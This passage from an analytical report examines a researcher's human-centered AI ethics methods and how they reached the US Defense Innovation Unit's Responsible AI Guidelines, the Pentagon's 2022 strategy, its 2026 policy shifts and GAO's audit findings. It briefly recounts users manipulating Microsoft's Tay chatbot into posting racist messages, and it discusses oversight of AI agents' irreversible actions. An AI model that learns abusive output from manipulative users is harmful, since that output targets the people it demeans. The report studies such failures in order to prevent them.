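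The reward needs careful design. One interviewee had worked at a company that paid employees a bonus if a failure they had warned about later happened. This bonus rewards accurate predictions, but an employee whose warning leads the company to fix the problem doesn't receive it.

When the podcast's host suggested that managers see ethics as a tax on their projects, Smith replied that taking three weeks instead of two would be "a win" if it protected people. She called this "slightly slower", but it is 50% longer, and a manager whose competitor is about to release a similar product may not consider the delay slight. Smith also said she mostly works on early prototypes, where she doesn't face this pressure.

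The *Digital Ethics Preliminary Screening Checklist* (2025), from the University of Rochester's Digital Innovation and Research Ethics Consultation Team, includes thresholds for pausing. It marks certain questions as critical safeguards, and a "No" to any of them should trigger an immediate pause and an ethics consultation. It also recommends a pause if a section has more than two answers of "No" or "Unclear". Smith's talks describe no comparable threshold. Adding one would make her checklist harder to ignore, although a team determined to release its product could still answer "Yes" to every question.

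Neither Smith's talks nor the interview study reports a test of whether these methods reduce harm. Smith's 2019 paper recommends usability testing, which is useful for checking whether people understand a system but does not measure whether harm falls. A direct test would need to be very large. Suppose one AI project in 100 causes serious harm, and misuse exercises halve that rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 4,700 projects that used the exercises and 4,700 that did not.

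Researchers could feasibly run a smaller experiment that randomly assigns some teams to an abusability exercise, gives others the same time for an ordinary design review, and counts the serious problems each group finds and fixes. Fewer problems at release would be better evidence of reduced harm than a completed form, but would not be proof.

### What a diverse team can miss

Smith relies heavily on diverse teams to anticipate harms. She argues that someone who has been stalked will imagine more ways to abuse a system than someone who has never feared for their safety. When her interviewer, a former touring musician, asked what he could contribute to military design, she pointed out that he knew about traveling in a cramped vehicle full of equipment, as soldiers do.

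*Lessons Learned*, from the nonprofit research organization MITRE, supports part of this argument. It warns that developers with similar backgrounds risk building their own assumptions about users into a system instead of relying on research evidence. But the need for evidence is also a reason not to rely on the team's imagination, however varied its members are. Six people cannot have lived through every situation in which a product might hurt someone, and it is unfair to expect a colleague to speak for everyone who shares their background.

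Smith's example of Tay shows how hard it is to establish the benefit of a diverse team. Microsoft released this chatbot on Twitter in 2016, and users soon taught it to post racist messages. Smith writes that a team including people from marginalized groups "might have" anticipated the abuse, which seems likely because such people often receive it. But any team could have found the problem by asking how strangers might misuse a bot that learned from them, and a diverse team under pressure to launch might not have asked. Research with people outside the team and monitoring after release would help catch what its members miss.

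### Control in name only

A team may foresee a harm but assign the job of preventing it to someone who can't do it, like the driver with two seconds to take the wheel. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) makes the general point that people often propose human oversight as a safeguard without specifying what it should involve.

*Building Trust in Human Machine Teams*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research center, lists friendly fire and unintentional harm to civilians among the risks of misplaced trust in military AI. Smith holds that responsibility stays with the soldier who makes the decision, because an AI system "doesn't have rights and responsibilities". That is a good reason not to blame the software, but it doesn't follow that the soldier should carry all the blame. If the soldier had four seconds to decide and the display hid a low confidence score, the engineers who designed the display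 and the commanders who approved it had more control over the outcome than the soldier did.

Smith's better answer is for designers to ask how to prevent an emergency long before it happens. She told Experiencing Data that her work has little to do with the trolley problem, a philosophical puzzle in which someone must choose which people a runaway trolley will kill. She wants designers to ask in advance where the trolley should stop and whom to notify. She added that an automatic stop can itself be dangerous, as it would be for a military vehicle under fire.

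AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, worsen the shortage of time. According to guidance from ethical.institute, an agent can take hundreds of actions in a single task, so nobody can review them all, but reviewing none may be negligent. If a person needs 20 seconds to check each of 300 actions, the review takes 100 minutes, and the reviewer will probably stop reading carefully well before the end.

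Smith's requirement that significant decisions be reversible suggests a way to divide the work. The agent could take reversible actions on its own, subject to spot checks, but would need approval for irreversible ones from a person with enough time and information to judge them. The team would have to classify the actions correctly, which is harder than it sounds. For example, the team can undo an agent's edits to a draft contract but can't take back the draft once the agent has emailed it to the other side.

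## How the ideas reached defense practice

The best-documented route from Smith's work into defense practice is the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which buys commercial technology for the US military. DIU released its Responsible AI Guidelines on November 15, 2021, as Vergun reported in *Defense Innovation Unit Publishes 'Responsible AI Guidelines'*. Smith wrote the report behind them with Jared Dunnmon, Bryce Goodman, Peter Kirechu and her SEI colleague Alex Van Deusen. A DIU spokesperson told VentureBeat's *AI Weekly* (2021) that the guidelines were "highly prescriptive and rooted in action", unlike most ethics guidelines. They were the first detailed guidance of their kind in defense procurement, according to FedScoop, but they applied only to DIU's own contractors.

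### Planning, development and deployment

Dunnmon, DIU's technical director for AI, described the guidelines to Federal News Network as three flow charts with worksheets, one set for each phase of a project. According to MeriTalk, officials and contractors design a system for a given problem during planning, write and evaluate the code during development, and use the system in practice during deployment. Vendors, their DoD partners and DIU's program managers all have to answer questions.

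The report includes two case studies, which Quantifind, a participating vendor, names in *New Guidelines Help Operationalize The Defense Department's "Ethical Principles for AI"*. One was a project to counter foreign malign influence. The other was a health care project with Google, Jenoptik and Enlitic.

Suppose a vendor in a health care project like that one offers software that marks suspicious areas on tissue slides for a military pathologist. The answers in the table are invented, but the topics come from VentureBeat's account and from *DIU Issues Step-by-Step Guidelines for Defense Stakeholders to Responsibly Use AI*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring.

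| Phase | What the team must settle | A useful answer | A thin answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | The task, the measure of success and the baseline; who will use the system, who could be harmed and how | Pathologists here miss 8 cancers in 100, and with the software they should miss no more than 5. A patient whose cancer they still miss will start treatment late. | The software is 95% accurate and will help doctors. |
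| Development | The effects of flawed data, and a plan for auditing the system | The training slides come from four hospitals and include few rare tumors. An outside auditor can see the test records. | We use high-quality data. |
| Deployment | Whether new data make the system worse, and whether new harms have appeared | Each month a second pathologist rereads 200 slides, including some that the software left unmarked. | We will monitor performance. |

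The baseline matters most in the planning answer. If 5 slides in 100 contain cancer, software that never marks anything is 95% accurate.

The Defense Innovation Unit's (DIU) *Responsible Artificial Intelligence 2022 in Review* describes what follows from a poor answer on the worksheet. The guidelines are not law, but a contract may require a company to follow them, and DIU usually confirms that it has by accepting the company's completed worksheet. A poor answer therefore leads to more discussion, and DIU can withhold its acceptance. But DIU also counts the process as successful if problems have "at least been surfaced and documented", even if nobody has solved them. A vendor that discloses that its software misses a rare tumor has filled in the worksheet well, but someone else must still decide whether a hospital should use the software.

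### What happened with 11 vendors

Eleven vendors piloted the guidelines in 2022. Many of their first answers were so short that DIU could not tell whether a project complied. DIU suggested allowing 2 to 6 hours for each worksheet, or about 6 to 18 hours over the three phases, and more for risky projects. Eighteen hours is less than half of the extra week that Smith had defended on the podcast.

The estimate does not include DIU's own staff. Each project had a DIU program manager, a technical expert and support from a team of specialists in responsible AI. DIU called the demand on people "considerable" and credited these experts with much of the success. A military office without such experts could get much less from the same worksheets.

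Some vendors worried about disclosing secrets. One hesitated to explain how it checked for unintended bias, in case the explanation revealed something about its algorithm. DIU promised confidentiality and explained that it wanted the measures the vendor used, not its source code, and the vendor agreed. DIU also recommended protecting companies from legal or contractual penalties when they report problems, which would address the fear of liability that Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic found in their interviews.

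Deployment was the weakest phase. DoD customers rarely set aside money to monitor a model after release and often had neither the staff nor the tools to do it, so they relied on vendors to monitor themselves. DIU knew of no case in which defense staff had audited a deployed AI system. In the pathology example, a hospital might change the dye it uses on its slides, and the software might start missing tumors. Only the vendor would be in a position to notice, and it would have a commercial reason not to look very hard. The first requirement of the human-centered pillar is to sense changes in the context of use over time, and by DIU's own account the department mostly hadn't paid for that.

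### Are responsible vendors better vendors?

In 2022, DIU reported a correlation between how well a company understood responsible AI and its overall performance, but gave no figures. With 11 vendors, even a fairly strong correlation of 0.5 would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.14 to 0.85, so the data would still be consistent with no correlation.

Even a real correlation would not show that responsible AI made the vendors perform better. A company with experienced engineers and time to spare will probably write better worksheets and build better software. The ratings may not have been independent, since a program manager who had just read an impressive worksheet might judge the rest of the vendor's work more kindly. To test for cause, DIU would need to give the worksheets to only some vendors, then have the products judged by people who didn't know which vendors had used them.

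DIU made a more modest recommendation, that the government could use a vendor's plan for responsible AI as an indicator of technical competence when choosing between bids. A plan can indicate competence without causing it, but the indicator may stop working once companies know about it, because a weak vendor can hire a consultant to write a good plan.

### Critics of the guidelines

The guidelines drew criticism within days. VentureBeat pointed out that they contain nothing about autonomous weapons, which some ethicists and researchers oppose altogether. DIU was using them on predictive health, underwater autonomy, predictive maintenance and supply chains, where the omission may have mattered less. It would matter a great deal for a weapon, which is meant to harm someone. A team that asks who could be harmed would have to separate the intended target from everyone else, and it couldn't use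 the worksheet to decide whether anyone should build the weapon at all.

Goodman replied that the guidelines were not a cure-all and might not apply to proposed national security systems that have no route to responsible deployment. That is a large concession, because those are the projects that most need to be stopped.

VentureBeat also cited research showing that techniques for reducing bias do not guarantee fair predictions, partly because bias can come from how a team frames the problem. Suppose a model uses past clinic visits to predict which soldiers will need medical care. It will miss soldiers who avoid the clinic, however carefully the team cleans its data. The team might notice this problem while filling out a planning worksheet, but only if someone involved knows that some soldiers hide their injuries.

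Other critics questioned whether DIU had listened to opponents. Input reported that the DoD named Meredith Whittaker, who had led protests at Google against military contracts, as a consultant on the project. A spokesperson for the AI Now Institute, where Whittaker was faculty director, said she had met program officials only once, to raise concerns, and suggested that the claim could amount to "ethics-washing". That meeting doesn't show that officials changed anything in response to her concerns.

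Vocabulary was another problem. CSET's *A Common Language for Responsible AI* argues that the DoD's five principles are not enough to put responsible AI into practice and that the department needs standard definitions. In Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Urged to Do More Against Biased Artificial Intelligence*, Ron Keesing of Leidos, a defense contractor, made a similar complaint about "fairness" and "bias", saying that people without formal definitions will "talk past each other". Two vendors could promise to reduce bias and mean different things, and DIU's program managers might accept both worksheets.

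### Did the white paper shape the guidelines?

The SEI's human-centered white paper was probably not the source of DIU's guidelines. DIU began its effort in March 2020, 15 months before the white paper came out in June 2021. DIU published its guidelines five months after that, so the paper could have influenced the final drafts.

Smith's earlier work fits the dates better. Her framework appeared in October 2019, and she posted her checklist in the same month that DIU began. Both the checklist and the worksheets have teams identify possible harms before they build. This similarity is weak evidence of borrowing, because most people trying to prevent harm would ask who might be hurt, and DIU also drew on practices from government, industry, universities and nonprofits.

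The evidence for influence through people is stronger, because the same few people raised similar questions from one project to the next. DIU wrote the guidelines with SEI researchers, and Smith and Van Deusen were two of the report's five authors. When Emerj, a market research firm, asked DIU about applying the guidelines in business, Dunnmon and Smith both responded. Smith, Van Deusen and Rachel Dzombak also prepared training slides on the DoD's "traceable" principle. In the Software Engineering Institute's *Responsible AI* (2022), they tell staff to challenge anyone who calls a system "unknowable", and to ask which measures a team is using and who is ultimately responsible.

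In her 2022 slides on the Pentagon strategy, Smith listed DIU's report, worksheets and workshops among the SEI's responsible AI efforts. The list is good evidence that the SEI took part, but it doesn't show who thought of which question. The case for the white paper's influence would be much stronger if a draft of the worksheets from before June 2021 lacked something distinctive that appeared in both the paper and the finished guidelines.

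### The Pentagon's 2022 strategy

The department had meanwhile been working on a broader plan. In May 2021 the deputy secretary of defense set out six "foundational tenets" for responsible AI: governance, warfighter trust, the product and acquisition lifecycle, requirements validation, a responsible AI ecosystem, and the AI workforce. The Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway of June 2022 turned the tenets into 64 lines of effort, each with an office to carry it out.

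Parts of the strategy closely resemble the human-centered pillar. The goal of the warfighter trust tenet is for operators to gain "justified confidence" in AI, which is close to what Smith calls calibrated trust. The governance tenet covers ways for users and developers to report concerns. But the tenets date from a month before the white paper, so the resemblance probably reflects ideas already common among people working on military AI.

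Smith wrote in 2022 that the SEI's AI Division was supporting the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which leads work on the strategy, "with multiple workplans". Her slides show that she explained the strategy to others, but not that she helped write it.

DIU's worksheets also reached the rest of the department through the CDAO's Responsible AI Toolkit, a web application for tracking whether a project follows the principles. According to CDAO's *DAGR SHIELD and the DoD RAI Toolkit*, the toolkit incorporates DIU's guidelines and worksheets along with other standards and more than 70 tools. The SEI seems to have contributed to it, since Robinson and Hanna's slides presenting it, *RAI Toolkit* (2023), carry Carnegie Mellon's copyright. In August 2023 the SEI's AI Division also began a task for the CDAO on templates for analyzing harms, which Carnegie Mellon University's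 *Impact Assessment / Harms Analysis Templates* (2023) introduces.

Tradewind AI's *Responsibility Flows Questionnaire*, part of the toolkit, covers who tracks changes in the deployment context and who can return to an earlier version. It also includes the question "Who decides when to deactivate the system?" Smith asked almost the same question. The similarity may reflect her influence, but any engineer who had shut down a faulty machine might have come up with it independently.

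In 2023 the SEI and the Pentagon's research and engineering office set up the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation. Such a center has to measure both reliance and performance, because operators who accept 95% of a system's outputs trust it too much if only 70% are correct. Smith led the SEI's Trust Lab by 2024, but it is unclear from that title whether she had a role in the center.

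Smith also wrote an SEI post on AI acquisition with Rishel, O'Hearn and Creel. Acquisition is a sensible place to apply her ideas because the government has the most power over a vendor before signing the contract. DIU had reached the same conclusion in 2022, when it recommended putting responsible AI into the first statement of work so that vendors could plan for it and price it.

### Do the principles survive in 2026?

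Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth changed the emphasis on January 9, 2026, with a strategy memorandum to senior leaders of the DoD, which the administration now calls the Department of War. The memorandum is subtitled "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance" (Department of War, 2026). Defense One (2026) called the department's AI ethics principles "conspicuously absent" from it. The outlet added that Hegseth had not explicitly rescinded the department's preference for meaningful human control, which could leave commanders to interpret the phrase in different ways or ignore it.

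Hegseth rejected one of the five principles by name. "Gone are the days of equitable AI," he said, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, and he redefined responsible AI in terms of objective truth and the department's warfighting mission. He was attacking what he called social justice "infusions", but the principle as written in 2020 was about minimizing unintended bias, which a fighting force also needs. For example, a target-recognition model that mistakes one region's farm trucks for military vehicles has an unintended bias that even a commander who cares only about hitting the right target would want fixed.

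The principles remain in the department's guidance, although its newest strategy leaves them out and its secretary has disowned one of them. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the subject in October 2026. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* still defines responsible AI as the approach that implements the ethical principles, and it treats the 2022 strategy as the document that assigns the work.

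GAO also reported that under the January strategy, the department is to use models free from usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. A usage policy is a vendor's own rule about what customers may do with its model. In her 2022 talk on implementing human-centered AI, Smith suggested that teams ask "What lines won't our AI cross?" A vendor could still ask that question under the new strategy, but the department would not want a model whose maker restricted lawful military uses.

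Later documents differ in their priorities. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes a June directive that calls for "robust, steerable, controllable" systems and clear lines of accountability, which overlap with the governable and responsible principles. In October, the Pentagon issued procurement guidance to support the president's directives on "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" in AI (Harper, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, 2026).

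The January reforms made DIU responsible for integrating commercial technology, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What to Watch as Pentagon Implements AI, Innovation Reforms*. It is unconfirmed whether DIU still requires its vendors to complete the worksheets as of late 2026.

### What GAO found in ten projects

GAO asked ten military services and agencies about one AI project each. Some were weapons, with uses such as target recognition (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). Seven respondents expected continuous monitoring of their system's outputs after deployment, and three didn't know. Four had not identified operational risks, and four reported that none of their project's requirements matched the department's tenets (EconoTimes, 2026, *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases*).

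Ten projects out of at least 378 cannot represent the department, as GAO cautioned. The survey ran from June to August 2025, months before Hegseth's strategy, so the strategy can't explain the gaps. Some of the gaps look like problems DIU had described three years earlier. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) recounts that an Air Force respondent complained that vendors' proprietary models lacked transparency, and that a Marine Corps respondent said responsible AI tools were unavailable on classified systems.

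Over-reliance on AI became a public controversy in 2026. *Newsweek* described press reports, citing US officials, that blamed it, along with outdated intelligence and ignored warnings, for a US strike that killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, Iran. Palantir, whose AI-enabled Maven system the military used in the war, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

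The department has also struggled to staff its oversight. Its council for coordinating responsible AI, on which DIU had represented the research and engineering office, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Four of the services and agencies told GAO that during the gap they had run into problems that collaboration could have helped with. In April 2026, nearly four years after the strategy was issued, 29 of its 64 lines of effort were still unfinished.

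Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that the CDAO's responsible AI division had filled three of its ten authorized positions by February 2026. GAO recommended that the department give the council a charter and address the division's staffing needs. The department agreed to both, although CDAO officials had told the auditors they were unlikely to fill the empty posts while the office was restructuring.
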